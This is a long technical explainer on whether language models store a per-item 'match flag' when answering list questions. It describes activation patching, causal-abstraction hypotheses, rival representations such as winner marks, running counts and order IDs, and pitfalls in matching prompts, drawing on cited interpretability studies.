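# Testing whether a language model stores a match flag in each item of a list

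## What a match flag would be, and how patching could reveal it

A match flag is a value that a language model may store in its internal representation of a list item to record whether that item meets a condition. Suppose a prompt asks "which is a fruit?" about the list "Cherry, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Drum", and the model answers "Cherry". The model may have checked each word against the question as it read the list, and stored a yes or no in its representation of that word. Or it may have stored no flags and compared the five words with the question only when it had to answer. Both methods produce the same output, so telling them apart requires an experiment on the model's internals.

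A question's *predicate* is the condition it sets, here "is a fruit". The same list also works for "which is a vehicle?" (Ambulance) and "which is a musical instrument?" (Drum), while Shirt and Pen satisfy none of the three predicates. If match flags exist, the model marks Cherry yes and the other four items no for the fruit question, and marks only Ambulance yes for the vehicle question. This dependence on the question distinguishes a flag from ordinary word meaning. The model's representation of "Cherry" presumably includes the fact that cherries are fruit, whatever the question, but a flag would record whether Cherry fits the question being asked.

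Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) proposed the match flag, which they call *is_match*, in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, a Northeastern University paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They tested for it in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (Llama-70B), which has 80 layers, and repeated the test in gemma-2-27b-it (Gemma-27B). Both models have public weights, which tests of this kind require because the experimenter has to read and overwrite numbers in the middle of a computation.

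### From prompt to answer

A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An item such as "Ambulance" may therefore occupy several tokens, and its *item state*, the hidden vectors that belong to it, may cover several positions.

Each token starts out as a vector, a long row of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two working parts. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then transforms what has collected at the token itself. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

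vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feedforward output

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to memory, because information that a layer adds along some set of directions persists there unless a later layer deletes it. A match flag would be a component that some layer adds to the stream at "Cherry" and that is still there when a later layer uses it.

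Attention is how anything gets from one token to another. At the receiving token, a head computes a vector called a query. At every token that might supply information, it computes a key and a value. The better the query fits a key, the more of that token's value the head copies across. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

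weight from token *i* to token *j* = softmax of (*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d*), taken over all *j* ≤ *i*

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the query at the end of the prompt scores 4 against the key of "Cherry" and 0 against each of the other four items, then Cherry gets a weight of 0.93 (leaving aside the rest of the prompt).

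The model converts the last token's final vector into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model samples the next token from them.

The condition *j* ≤ *i* in the attention formula is the *causal mask*. It means a token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at "Cherry" depend only on the word "Cherry" and the text before it.

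In a *question-last prompt*, which gives the list before the predicate, the causal mask prevents any item state from encoding whether the item matches. If the same list is run once with the fruit question and once with the vehicle question, the vectors at "Cherry" are identical because the two texts are identical up to that point. In a *question-first prompt*, the predicate comes before the list, so every item state can depend on it and could contain a match flag, though it need not.

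Models use information that items pick up from the text before them. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.54% when it came after them. When the passage came first but the option tokens were blocked from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.46%. Copying option states from a passage-first run into the middle and later layers of a passage-last run recovered 6 of the percentage points lost by putting the passage last. The option states in the passage-first order evidently contained useful information from the passage. That information could have been a verdict on each option, but a general representation of what the option meant in light of the passage would give the same result.

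### Two routes to "Cherry"

One question-first prompt is "Which of these is a fruit? Options: Cherry, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Drum. Answer:". On the *eager route*, an attention head at "Cherry" copies the category from the question. A feedforward network then combines the requested category with the information that a cherry is a fruit, and adds a match flag to the residual stream. At "Shirt", the same components add a signal for no match, or add nothing. The checking is finished before the final colon, so an attention head there only needs a query that aligns with keys containing the match flag.

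On the *lazy route*, the item states hold the meanings of the words but no match flag that the answer depends on. The residual stream at the colon holds the predicate, and an attention head turns it into a query that matches the keys of the fruit items. The head compares the predicate with each item by taking the dot product of query and key. Sen Sharma and colleagues found heads that work this way and named them filter heads.

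Programmers face the same choice between eager and lazy evaluation. An eager program tests every element of a list as soon as it can and saves the results, while a lazy program waits to test an element until a later step needs the result.

In a single attention head, the two routes differ in which side of the query-key product changes with the question. On the eager route, the keys change, while the query at the colon could be the same for fruit, vehicles and instruments because it only has to pick out a yes. On the lazy route, the query changes and the keys stay the same. Real models have thousands of heads and may mix the two routes, but even with one head, a plot of where it attends does not reveal which route produced the attention weight, because the weight lands on "Cherry" either way.

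Accuracy is no more informative than the plot. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested four models on the same 1,024 object lists, once with the question before the list and once with it after. Every model scored above 98% in both orders. Llama-70B scored 99.32% both times. Llama-8B changed the most, scoring about one point lower when the question came last, while Gemma-9B scored slightly higher.

When the question comes last, the causal mask rules out the eager route, yet the models still get almost everything right. They could do the same thing when the question comes first, and a model with flags would score just as well, so a near-perfect score on question-first prompts is not evidence for or against a flag. With Ok and Lee's passages, the order made a difference of nearly 15 points, presumably because relating an option to a passage at the last moment is much harder than recognising a fruit.

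Timing the model would not distinguish the two routes. An ordinary program that works eagerly spends more time early on. A transformer passes every token through every layer whether or not there is anything to check, so reading "Cherry" takes the same amount of computation on both routes.

### Patching in three runs

*Activation patching* means replacing an internal activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and observing the effect on the output. In the standard example, which Lincroft and colleagues use, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, inserts it at the corresponding place in the Colosseum run, and checks whether the model now answers "Paris".

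The test for a match flag uses two prompts with the same list but different questions. Patching copies activations from the model's run on the *source prompt* into its run on the *destination prompt*. Both prompts put the question before the list.

1. Source run. The model reads the vehicle question and the list, and answers "Ambulance". The experimenter saves the vectors at all five items, at every layer.
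2. Destination run. The model reads the fruit question and the same list, and answers "Cherry". The experimenter notes the logits of "Cherry" and "Ambulance".
3. Patched run. The model reads the fruit prompt again, but at each of the five items the experimenter overwrites the vectors with those saved from the source run. All other tokens, including the question and the final colon, compute their vectors as usual from whatever they find.

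If the model relies on flags, its answer should switch to "Ambulance", because the inserted item states mark Ambulance as a match and Cherry as a non-match. If it compares the items with the question only at the end, its answer should remain "Cherry", because the inserted state for that item still represents cherry and the question in the prompt is still about fruit.

Overwriting Ambulance alone would be a weaker test, because Cherry would keep its "yes" flag from the fruit question and both items would then be marked as matches.

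Deleting an item state would be a worse test than patching it. If the vectors at "Cherry" were set to zero, the model would probably stop answering "Cherry" whichever route it used, because the zeros remove the word along with any flag. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching from a closely matched prompt for this reason. A vector contains many pieces of information, and the choice of source prompt determines which of them change. Here the word and the surrounding list are the same in both runs, so any difference between the two states of "Cherry" comes from the question, either directly or through earlier tokens.

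Placing the question last in both prompts also provides a check on the code. The saved item states are then identical to the ones they replace, so the patch should not change the output at all, and any change means the code has a fault.

The answer itself is a coarse thing to measure, so researchers usually track a number behind it. One suitable score is the logit of "Ambulance" minus the logit of "Cherry". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use the established name *indirect effect* for the change in such a score:

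indirect effect = score in the patched run − score in the destination run

If the score is −8 in the destination run and −3 in the patched run, the model still answers "Cherry". But the patch has moved the score 5 logits towards "Ambulance", a shift that counting answers alone would miss.

### Reading the outcome

If the answer changes to "Ambulance", the item states contained information that depended on the question, and the model used it to choose its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda's general rule is that such a result shows the inserted activations were sufficient to produce the source behaviour in the destination prompt. That conclusion applies only to prompts like the ones in the experiment.

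A changed answer also doesn't show what form the information takes. The patch moved entire item states, including everything in them that differed between the two questions. That difference could be a yes-or-no flag, but it could also be a copy of the category ("vehicle") in each item state, since the eager route starts by fetching the category from the question. A changed answer therefore supports the idea that the model prepares something at the items, but it supports the flag only to the extent that other experiments rule out the alternatives.

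If the model stores a match flag in each item, the patch should switch the answer to "Ambulance". A switch to "Shirt", or to no item at all, would suggest that the patch had damaged the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage can also look like success in the logit score. A patch that merely makes the model less certain will lower the logit for "Cherry" and so raise "Ambulance" relative to it. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

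If the answer stays "Cherry", the model may still have stored flags. Lincroft and colleagues read an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lay elsewhere in the model, which is too strong. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits that behave like an OR gate, in which either of two components can produce the output without the other, so disrupting one of them changes nothing. Similarly, a model could store flags and normally use them, but also be able to compare the items with the question at the last moment. If the flags pointed to Ambulance and the late comparison pointed to Cherry, the late comparison might determine the answer, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that there had never been a flag.

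The answer could stay the same for other reasons. The patch may have missed the place where the model stores the flag, which could be the comma after an item rather than the item's own tokens. Or the item states may contain a flag that no later computation uses. An unchanged answer shows only that this particular replacement was not enough to redirect the model on these prompts.

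## Stating the claim, its rivals and what each predicts

The claim that a language model stores a match flag in each item of a list has five parts, and each needs its own evidence. Finding a patch that changes the model's answer is not enough to establish the whole claim.

1. The match can be read from the item state. A classifier that receives only the vectors at "Cherry" can tell whether Cherry fits the question. The evidence is its accuracy on items and questions absent from its training data. Some researchers report such classifiers for the correct option in multiple-choice questions.
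2. The item state affects the answer. The evidence is a patch: overwriting the item state changes the answer, or at least moves the logits.
3. It does so because of the match result. The evidence has to come from prompts where the match result points to one answer and everything else that varies with the question points to another.
4. The stored value is two-valued and means the same for every predicate. A "yes" taken from a fruit question has to work as a "yes" when the question is about vehicles. An olive, if the model accepts it as a fruit at all, has to count for as much as a cherry.
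5. The model mostly relies on the flag. Erasing the flags has to ruin most answers, which will not happen if the model can easily fall back on a comparison at the end.

The claims are listed roughly from weak to strong, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a model could depend almost entirely on its item states and still store a graded score in them instead of a yes or no.

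Reading the match with a classifier is the weakest evidence because the classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by establishing what a representation encodes purely through its causal effects. The strongest claim is that the model relies only on the flag. Sen Sharma and colleagues explicitly do not claim this for Llama-70B, since they also found traces of the predicate at the end of question-first prompts.

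### The flag hypothesis as a causal model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from the others. For a predicate *P* and a list of items *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>5</sub>, the flag hypothesis is

*f<sub>i</sub>* = *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), which is 1 if the item satisfies the predicate and 0 if it does not

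answer = the item *x<sub>i</sub>* with *f<sub>i</sub>* = 1

With the fruit question and the list "Cherry, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Drum", the flags are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The predicate *P* does not appear in the second line, so the question influences the answer only through the flags. Once the flags are set, changing the question should not change the answer. On the lazy route there is no *f<sub>i</sub>*, so the second line would have to include *P*.

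An intervention on a causal model replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *f*<sub>4</sub> is 1, the model answers "Ambulance", even though *P* is still "is a fruit". An *interchange intervention* takes the fixed values from a run on a second input. For the fruit and vehicle questions it goes like this:

1. Compute the flags for the vehicle question: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.
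2. Compute the flags for the fruit question: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.
3. Overwrite the fruit flags with the vehicle flags, and compute the answer: Ambulance.

These are the three runs of activation patching, worked out on paper. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether the network also outputs "Ambulance".

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A causal model with two true-or-false inputs returns false for the input (false, true), but returns true if an intervention sets one of its intermediate variables to true. A tiny neural network given the same input outputs −1.2, which counts as false because only outputs above 0 count as true. Changing the network's first hidden unit from −0.34 to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48. Both answers therefore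 change from false to true, as they should if the hidden unit plays the same causal role as the intermediate variable.

In a large model, a researcher first has to propose which activations represent each variable. Geiger and colleagues call this proposal an *alignment*. It divides the network's activations into one group for each variable in the causal model, plus a leftover group for activations not assigned to any variable. It also maps the settings of each group to values of its variable. The whole-state patch pairs *f*<sub>1</sub> with all the vectors at "Cherry", while narrower tests pair it with a few learned directions in those vectors.

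The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines it as the proportion of interchange interventions in which the causal model and the network produce the same output. If the flag model predicts the network's answer after 83 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 83%. But the theory doesn't specify which swaps to include, and a wrong hypothesis can score 100% if none of the chosen swaps can reveal its errors.

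The framework also gives a meaning to "two-valued". The vectors at "Cherry" consist of thousands of numbers, and no two prompts will produce exactly the same ones. An alignment may merge many settings into a single value if the differences between them don't affect what happens next. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks at a target because it is crimson is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Suppose the flag signal has strength 7 at "Cherry" and 4 at "Olive". If the rest of the model treats both simply as matches, the two-valued description is right. But if the model prefers "Cherry" because its signal is stronger, the description leaves out a difference that affects the answer.

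The second line of the flag model refers to "the item with *f<sub>i</sub>* = 1", which is well defined only when exactly one item matches. Other questions need other rules for turning flags into an answer. The rule for "what is the first fruit?" takes the lowest-numbered item with a flag of 1, the rule for "what is the last fruit?" takes the highest-numbered one, and the rule for "how many are fruit?" adds up the flags. The flags should be the same for all three questions, because only the rule changes.

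### What else an item state could hold

A *winner mark* records that an item is the answer to give, whereas a match flag records only that the item satisfies the predicate. If a list contains two fruits and the question asks for the first, both fruits should get a match flag but only the first should get a winner mark.

If the model instead stores a *graded relevance score* for how well each item fits, it answers with the highest-scoring item. When asked for a fruit from a list that contains none, it would tend to name the most fruit-like item, since some item still has the highest score. If the list has both a cherry and an olive, the cherry scores higher wherever it appears. If both items had equal match flags, the choice would depend on something else, such as their order.

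The item state might instead contain a *copy of the predicate*, such as the word "fruit", and leave the comparison for later. A whole-state patch cannot rule this out, because it moves "ambulance" and "vehicle" together. The two hypotheses predict different results if an experimenter can transfer only the part of the state that depends on the question. Suppose that part moves from "Cherry", under the fruit question, to "Shirt", under the vehicle question. A flag would mark Shirt as a match, whereas a copy of the predicate would attach "fruit" to Shirt, and the later comparison would give no match because a shirt is not a fruit.

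Some rivals build up along the list. A *running note* records whether any match has appeared so far, and a *running count* records how many. In terms of the flags,

note at item *i* = the largest of *f*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *f<sub>i</sub>*

count at item *i* = *f*<sub>1</sub> + ... + *f<sub>i</sub>*

After "Cherry", the note and the count both stay at 1 for the rest of the list, so "Drum" has a 1 even though it is not a fruit. The model could still find "Cherry" by looking for where the value changes.

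An *order ID* gives an item's place in the list and contains nothing about the question, so some later token would have to hold the information that item 1 is the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that Llama-70B carries such information. They copied the vectors at the last two tokens of one prompt into another prompt with a different list. Patching the middle layers raised the score of the item that fitted the source question. It also raised, by less, the score of the item in the same position as the source answer. In a separate test, they copied only the queries of the filter heads. Averaging these queries over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions removed some of the information about order, and the patch then succeeded 7 to 10 percentage points more often.

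Both prompts list the same items in the same order, so the swap leaves every order ID unchanged. A switch from "Cherry" to "Ambulance" therefore cannot come from order IDs. If the source list had a different order, the patch could change the answer even if the model stored no flag.

Finally, the model may store the flag but not use it. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports something close to this in models that take images as well as text. On synthetic pictures of Go boards with quantities well beyond the training range, the models failed to count, but simple classifiers could still read the quantity from the visual part of the model. Similarly, a classifier would detect an unused flag with perfect accuracy, but patching the flag would not change the answer.

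The table below gives the values each hypothesis predicts for the five items, in order. The list with one fruit is the usual "Cherry, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Drum". The list with no fruit has Lamp in place of Cherry, and the list with two fruits has Peach in place of Drum.

| Stored in the item states | No fruit: "which is a fruit?" | One fruit: "which is a fruit?" | Two fruits: "first fruit?" | Two fruits: "last fruit?" | Two fruits: "how many fruits?" | Two fruits: "first that is not a fruit?" |
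|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match flag | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Winner mark | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | unknown while reading | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Relevance score | low but uneven | high at Cherry | high at Cherry and Peach | high at Cherry and Peach | high at Cherry and Peach | high at Shirt, Pen and Ambulance |
| Copy of the predicate | "fruit" at all five | "fruit" at all five | "fruit" at all five | "fruit" at all five | "fruit" at all five | "not fruit" at all five |
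| Running note | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Running count | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 2 | 1 1 1 1 2 | 1 1 1 1 2 | 0 1 2 3 3 |
| Order ID | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Flag that nothing reads | same as match flag | same as match flag | same as match flag | same as match flag | same as match flag | same as match flag |

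If the model flags items for the negated condition as stated, "Cherry" gets 0 and "Shirt" gets 1. It could also flag the fruits as usual, giving the values 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and select the items without a flag in a later step. The model would still store a result for each item, but that result would be for "is a fruit", which is only part of the predicate.

### Why one match is not enough

If every list in an experiment contains exactly one match and every question asks for it, the matching item is always the answer. The winner mark then equals the match flag at every item, so an interchange intervention copies the same values under both hypotheses, and both predict the same output. More prompts of this kind will not distinguish the two hypotheses.

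Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for the flag on lists of this kind, in a task they call *SelectOne*. Their results therefore cannot show whether Llama-70B marks the items that match or the item it will give as the answer.

The position of the match also matters. If the only fruit is last in the list, the values of a match flag, a winner mark, a running note and a running count are all 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Putting the fruit first separates the note and the count from the flag and the mark.

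A list with two matches can separate the match flag from the winner mark without decomposing the vectors. Suppose the question is "what is the first fruit?" and we save the state of "Peach" from the list "Cherry, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Peach", where Peach matches but does not win because Cherry comes first. We then insert that state at "Peach" in "Lamp, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Peach", where Peach is the only fruit. If the state holds a match flag, the flag is still 1 and the model should still answer "Peach". If it holds a winner mark, the insertion changes the mark from 1 to 0 and the logit for "Peach" should fall. A late comparison could keep the answer at "Peach" in either case, so the logit is worth checking even if the answer doesn't change.

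Sen Sharma and colleagues have tasks that ask for the first match, the last match or the number of matches, though they report no flag tests on them. Llama-70B is less reliable on these tasks. With the question after the list, it scored 78.42% on first matches, 87.01% on last matches and 67.38% on counting, so an experimenter would have to keep only the prompts it answers correctly.

Counting may also use a different mechanism from selecting an item. When Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled the filter heads they had found for each task, accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5% for *SelectOne* and 13.1% for first matches, but only to 89.8% for counting. If an experiment with "how many" questions finds a running count and no flags, the same may not be true for questions like "which is a fruit?".

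### Counters and cursors in real models

Language models build up running counts. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025, CVPR 2026), Hasani, Izadi and colleagues studied models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on lists of up to nine items. They copied the vectors at one list item into a small separate prompt that asked for a count, and recorded the model's answer. For lists such as "apple, apple, apple", with the question placed before the list, each of the first five items yielded its own position with a probability of about 1.00, and the ninth did so with a probability of 0.84. When every item was a different fruit, the numbers were much less clear after the third item.

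Another of their experiments separates a running count from a set of flags. Take a source list of six apples and a destination list of four, and overwrite the first two items of the destination with the last two from the source. If the model adds up flags, the answer should stay at 4, since each inserted state still belongs to an apple that matches. A running count would arrive at 6 and then continue over the remaining two apples to 8. In general,

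predicted answer = items in source + items in destination − items patched

Hasani and colleagues scored this prediction by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted number and the fall in the probability of the original one. With the question first, Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.90 when two items were patched. The score was 0.23 when one item was patched, so patching a single state did not reliably reset the count.

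When the question came last, the score for two patched items fell to 0.16. Match flags would also produce a stronger effect when the question comes first, so the difference between the two orders can show that the model prepares something while reading the list, but not what it prepares.

In a list of only apples, the number of matches so far equals the item's place in the list, so the experiments with repeated items cannot fully separate a count of matches from an order ID. Lists with grouped items help separate them. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the stored numbers at the ends of the groups were 2, 3 and 4, where an order ID would have given 2, 5 and 9. But the counter didn't keep an accurate tally of matches either. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the number stored at the last apple was 4 instead of 6. The count restarted after the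 three oranges, although it continued across an interruption of a single item.

Some of the count was stored outside the items, and Hasani and colleagues could read it from the commas, often more clearly than from the items themselves. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* repeats the two-item patch with and without the comma between the items. For Llama3, patching the items alone gave a score of 0.42, the comma alone 0.45, and both together 0.78, so patching only the items would have missed a good part of the effect.

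A running count may also develop differently across the layers than match flags do. If each item passes its total to the next, every step uses at least one layer, because a token can only receive what earlier tokens computed at a lower layer. Hasani and colleagues found that larger numbers became readable at later layers, with the counts from 1 to 9 appearing between about layer 5 and layer 16. All five match flags could appear at the same depth, because the check at "Drum" does not need the result of the check at "Cherry". This difference is only a hint, since a model could also compute a count in one step by attending to all the earlier items at once.

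Models that produce lists also have to keep track of which entries they have already given. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The model saw a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and had to list the letters in, for example, every heart. It could track its progress as a count ("two answers done"), a set ("panels 2 and 4 done") or a position ("done up to panel 4"). The set is the closest to a flag on every finished entry.

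Gandikota and colleagues built a pair of prompts for which each possibility led to a different letter. In the source run, the model had already given the letters from panels 2 and 4. The destination image had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model had not yet given any answer. They copied the vector at the source's latest comma into the destination's final colon, one layer at a time. After the patch,

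- a count of two would make the model skip two hearts and answer from panel 3,
- a set containing panels 2 and 4 would leave panel 1 as the first unfinished heart,
- a position at panel 4 would send the model on to panel 6.

At layer 20, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. It gave the answer predicted by a set in at most 1.2% of cases at layers 20 and 21. But at layers 13 to 18 it answered from panel 3 in 78 to 91% of cases, so the same comma held a count before it held a position. Patching only at layer 15 would therefore have led to a different conclusion than patching at layer 20.

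The model evidently tracked its progress using the letters already written as well as the position. When Gandikota and colleagues made it start with the second answer and then the first, it went on to the third in 87.2% of lists instead of repeating the second. Their experiment concerns finished answers in a picture, not items that satisfy a predicate, so it isn't direct evidence against match flags, but it shows how to choose prompts so that every rival explanation predicts a different output.

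### When the verdict depends on later text

For some questions, the model cannot correctly flag an item as it reads it. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, an online post, gives the example of asking which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors. If the first option is "rock", the answer depends on the second option, because rock beats scissors but loses to paper. The causal mask prevents the vectors at "rock" from depending on the second option, so the model cannot store the verdict there. The same problem occurs when a detail that affects the answer comes after the options.

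The winner mark for "what is the last fruit?" has the same problem, so the table has no values for it. At "Cherry", the model cannot determine whether another fruit will follow. It can still store the fact that Cherry is a fruit, so a match flag is still possible for this question. But for "which is the largest?" and "which is the odd one out?", whether an item satisfies the predicate depends on the rest of the list. By the second hand in rock-paper-scissors, the model has all the input it needs and could store "the first option wins", but this would be a pointer to another item, not a flag in the state of the item that wins.

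A model can therefore store flags only for predicates that it can evaluate from the item and the text before it, such as "is a fruit" or "repeats an earlier word". If a model can answer the rock-paper-scissors question, it must have another way of comparing options, but it could still use flags for fruit.

The post also reports an experiment that, if interpreted simply, would be evidence against flags more broadly. Its author took three pairings of a Llama 3 model with a type of question, each with at least 90% accuracy whether the question came before or after the options, and identified the attention heads that contributed most directly to the correct answer. These were nearly the same heads in both orders, so the author concluded that the models mainly use a mechanism that does not need flags. However, a head that contributes directly to the output may simply carry the chosen option to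 the end of the prompt, and the model could use the same head for this however it made the choice. The author acknowledges that a circuit that reads flags might use the same heads, in which case this analysis could not distinguish the two mechanisms.

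## Building the prompts and choosing the score

In the basic pair of prompts for a flag test, one asks "which is a fruit?" and the other asks "which is a vehicle?" about the same list, "Cherry, Shirt, Pen, Ambulance, Drum". Other small differences between the prompts can produce an effect that looks like a flag, or hide a real one, so the experimenter has to match the prompts before patching.

### Matching the two prompts

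Both prompts should contain the same items in the same order, so that the two states of "Cherry" can differ only because of the question. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) kept the question and changed the item instead. They gave three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and changed the number to change the verdict. In Gemma-3-4B, patching the number's token altered the answer most often at layers 14 and 15, and they concluded that the model first evaluates the condition there. But the inserted vector came from a different number, so it could contain that number as well as a verdict. Changing the question instead of the item avoids this problem. They discuss a similar doubt about the signal they found at the end of the prompt, and note that a patch between rules with different thresholds would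 settle it.

To change the question, replacing "fruit" with another ordinary word is better than scrambling it with random noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". On intact sentences, the heads that copy the name gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When that "John" was replaced with "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern with the names' roles reversed. Noise on "fruit" could likewise disrupt the model's search for a match instead of redirecting it.

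The two questions should also have the same number of tokens. If "musical instrument" takes one token more than "fruit", every item in the instrument prompt sits one place further along. Copying vectors by position from that prompt to the fruit prompt would then put the vector of the token before "Cherry" onto "Cherry", and Cherry's own vector onto the comma. The code may give no warning. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score answers, describes a patching function that cuts the source activations to the target's length and copies the positions they share. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, avoided the problem by building 45 sets of short Python programs in which each changed passage has the same number of tokens in all four of their models. Copying from "Cherry" to "Cherry" regardless of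 position would also put the vectors in the right place, but the item's distance from the question would still differ.

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) had a more serious problem with length. The study looked for attention heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has appeared before, as a Bloom filter does. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, and the more it stores, the more often it wrongly reports a new item as already present. One head, L3H0, followed the theoretical curve almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) as the number of distinct tokens grew, but prompts with more distinct tokens were also longer. When Balogh padded every prompt to 200 tokens, both L3H0 and ordinary heads gave a false positive for every new token, whether the prompt contained 5 distinct tokens or 180.

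Balogh reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends to everything earlier in the prompt. Another head, L1H11, passed the control because its false positives rose from 62.7% with 5 distinct tokens to 100% with 50. Balogh attributes L3H0's original curve to prompt length, but this fits poorly with a further control, in which lengthening the prompt from 55 to 200 tokens while keeping 50 distinct tokens had no effect on L3H0. The cause of the curve remains unclear, but the Bloom-filter interpretation of L3H0 fails whether or not prompt length explains it.

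Flag experiments that vary the number of items have the same risk. If a patch works less often on lists of twelve than on lists of four, the cause could be the extra items or the extra distance between the question and the answer. Padding the shorter prompts to the same length separates these two possible causes.

No two items in a list should begin with the same token, because the experimenter usually scores only the first token of the answer. For "Ukulele" that token is "Uk". If a list contained both "Tennis ball" and "Tennis racket", the experimenter could not tell from the output "Tennis" which one the model had chosen. Sen Sharma and colleagues excluded such lists.

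They also made sure that the source answer, the destination answer and the target of the patch were three different items. In the basic pair, "Ambulance" is both the source answer and the item that the inserted states should mark as a match, so a patch that only copied the source answer would look like a success. The experimenter can rule this out by adding a third question. The end of the prompt comes from the vehicle question, the item states come from the musical instrument question, and both are inserted into the fruit prompt. If the model answers "Drum", it has copied neither the source answer nor the destination answer.

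Thavarasa and Sukumar also separated the verdict (whether the condition is true) from the answer word, by adding prompts with the rule reversed, so that the correct answer for a number above 5 was "cat". In Gemma-3-4B, patching the last token transferred the verdict at layers 20 to 22 and the answer word from layer 23 on. If they had only changed the number, the answer would have switched at all of these layers, and they could not have told which of the two was being transferred.

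### Two leaks at the end of the prompt

Patches at the end of the prompt are useful for changing which predicate the model uses when it answers. Sen Sharma and colleagues found two ways unwanted information affects these patches.

Their prompts end with the word "Answer" and a colon. The model processes "Answer" without access to the colon that follows, so it may already start selecting the matching item there. If the experimenter patches only the colon, attention at the colon can still retrieve a result computed at "Answer" from the original question. The remedy is to patch both tokens, which requires both prompts to end in the same two tokens. For lists of objects, copying the queries of the filter heads at the colon alone made the target the top item in 81.9% of cases, compared with 86.3% for both tokens. For professions, nationalities and landmarks, patching the colon alone worked better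 by less than a percentage point. Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that the leak of information from "Answer" mattered less than they had expected.

A whole-state patch that covers every layer does not have this leak. The item states come before "Answer" and the colon, so both tokens compute their vectors from the inserted states.

The other leak is the order ID, which can travel with the predicate. In some of the failed patches, the model chose the item in the position where the source answer had been. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that this happens because the filter heads lie at several different layers, so the query of a later head may include what earlier heads have already found. Averaging the queries over *n* source prompts with the answer in different places reduces this leak:

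average query = (*q*<sub>1</sub> + ... + *q<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*

If each query is roughly the sum of a predicate part and a position part, averaging keeps the predicate part and blends the position parts so that no single position dominates. This would explain why the averaged queries succeeded more often than single ones.

This leak is harder to detect when both prompts use the same list, because the item in the source answer's position is then the source answer itself. A copied predicate and a copied order ID both lead to "Ambulance". For a patch at the end of the prompt, we can distinguish the two by using a source list in a different order.

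### Commas and line breaks

The model's activations at the comma after "Cherry" can depend on both the question and the item, so the model could store the match flag there. For an item such as "Air fryer", the comma may be a better place than the item's first token, which does not identify the object. Hasani and colleagues found running counts at commas. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite work by Tulchinskii and colleagues on heads that attend to the line break after the correct option in multiple-choice prompts that put the question first.

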